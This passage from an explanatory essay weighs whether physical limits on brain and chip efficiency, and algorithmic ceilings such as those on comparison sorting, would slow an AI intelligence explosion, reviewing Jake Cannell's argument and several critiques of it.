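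The narrower claim also had problems. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* invited people to test the argument, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at once, so the wire does not copy a bit from one nanometre to the next. A commenter called spxtr calculated that an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable could carry data with less than a hundredth of the loss that Cannell considered the minimum. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became "much more skeptical", but still thought much of what Cannell said about design trade-offs was sensible.

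Yudkowsky objected that each signal between neurons involves thousands of molecules and ions, and that the brain spends energy pumping all of them back. Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also doubt that brains are near the limit. David Wolpert, in *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), expected the machinery that sends a bit along a nerve fibre to be very far from that limit. Jess Riedel, in *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), noted that most of the heat in a brain comes from processes unrelated to computing, such as cell maintenance.

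Cannell's argument fails as a claim about thermodynamics. His conclusion about ordinary chips is better supported, because Ho and colleagues used a more standard method and found that the efficiency of such chips could rise only about 200-fold. One of them, Ege Erdil, had shared the prize for challenging Cannell. An AI probably could not make ordinary chips a million times more efficient, however well it redesigned them.

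That matters less for an intelligence explosion than Cannell suggests. Byrnes remarked that if an AI used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would cost about a dollar an hour. Cannell replied that all the world's power could run only 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each, but that is many times the number of scientists alive.

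His case about software is weaker, and he himself called it "softer and less quantitative". He argues that a vastly better way to learn is unlikely, because evolution and engineers have both searched widely and found similar methods. But *Brain Efficiency* accepts that language models need far more words than people do, so AI could improve a great deal even if nothing could learn better than a brain.

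### What the distance to a ceiling reveals

Sorting a list by comparing items in pairs is already close to its algorithmic ceiling. Any such method needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case to sort a million items, and merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19 million. A superintelligence could therefore reduce the worst case by at most about 2.4 per cent.

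Growth can be slow or stop early even when the ceiling is far away. Light travels about a million times as fast as an airliner, yet airliners are hardly any faster than they were in the 1960s, because fuel costs and air resistance limited them first. Forethought estimates that better software, better chips and more power on Earth could together yield a gain of about 10²³ times. That estimate is compatible with an explosion, centuries of slow growth or a halt next year. In Davidson and Houlden's model, if *r* starts at 0.6, progress slows from the beginning even when the ceiling is 16 years of progress away.

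People who doubt an intelligence explosion sometimes ignore how distant a limit is. Arifette and Dabert, two students who wrote about self-improvement for a hackathon, list Landauer's limit among their reasons for thinking the danger less urgent. This is close to the fallacy that Yudkowsky calls "bounded, therefore harmless". A limit 5 million times beyond present chips would not protect anyone from an AI that needed only a thousandfold improvement to become dangerous. The 200-fold ceiling on ordinary chips could matter much sooner. If AI made the next 21 years of efficiency gains in two, it would reach that ceiling and then need a new kind of computer, or many more of the existing kind and the power to run them.
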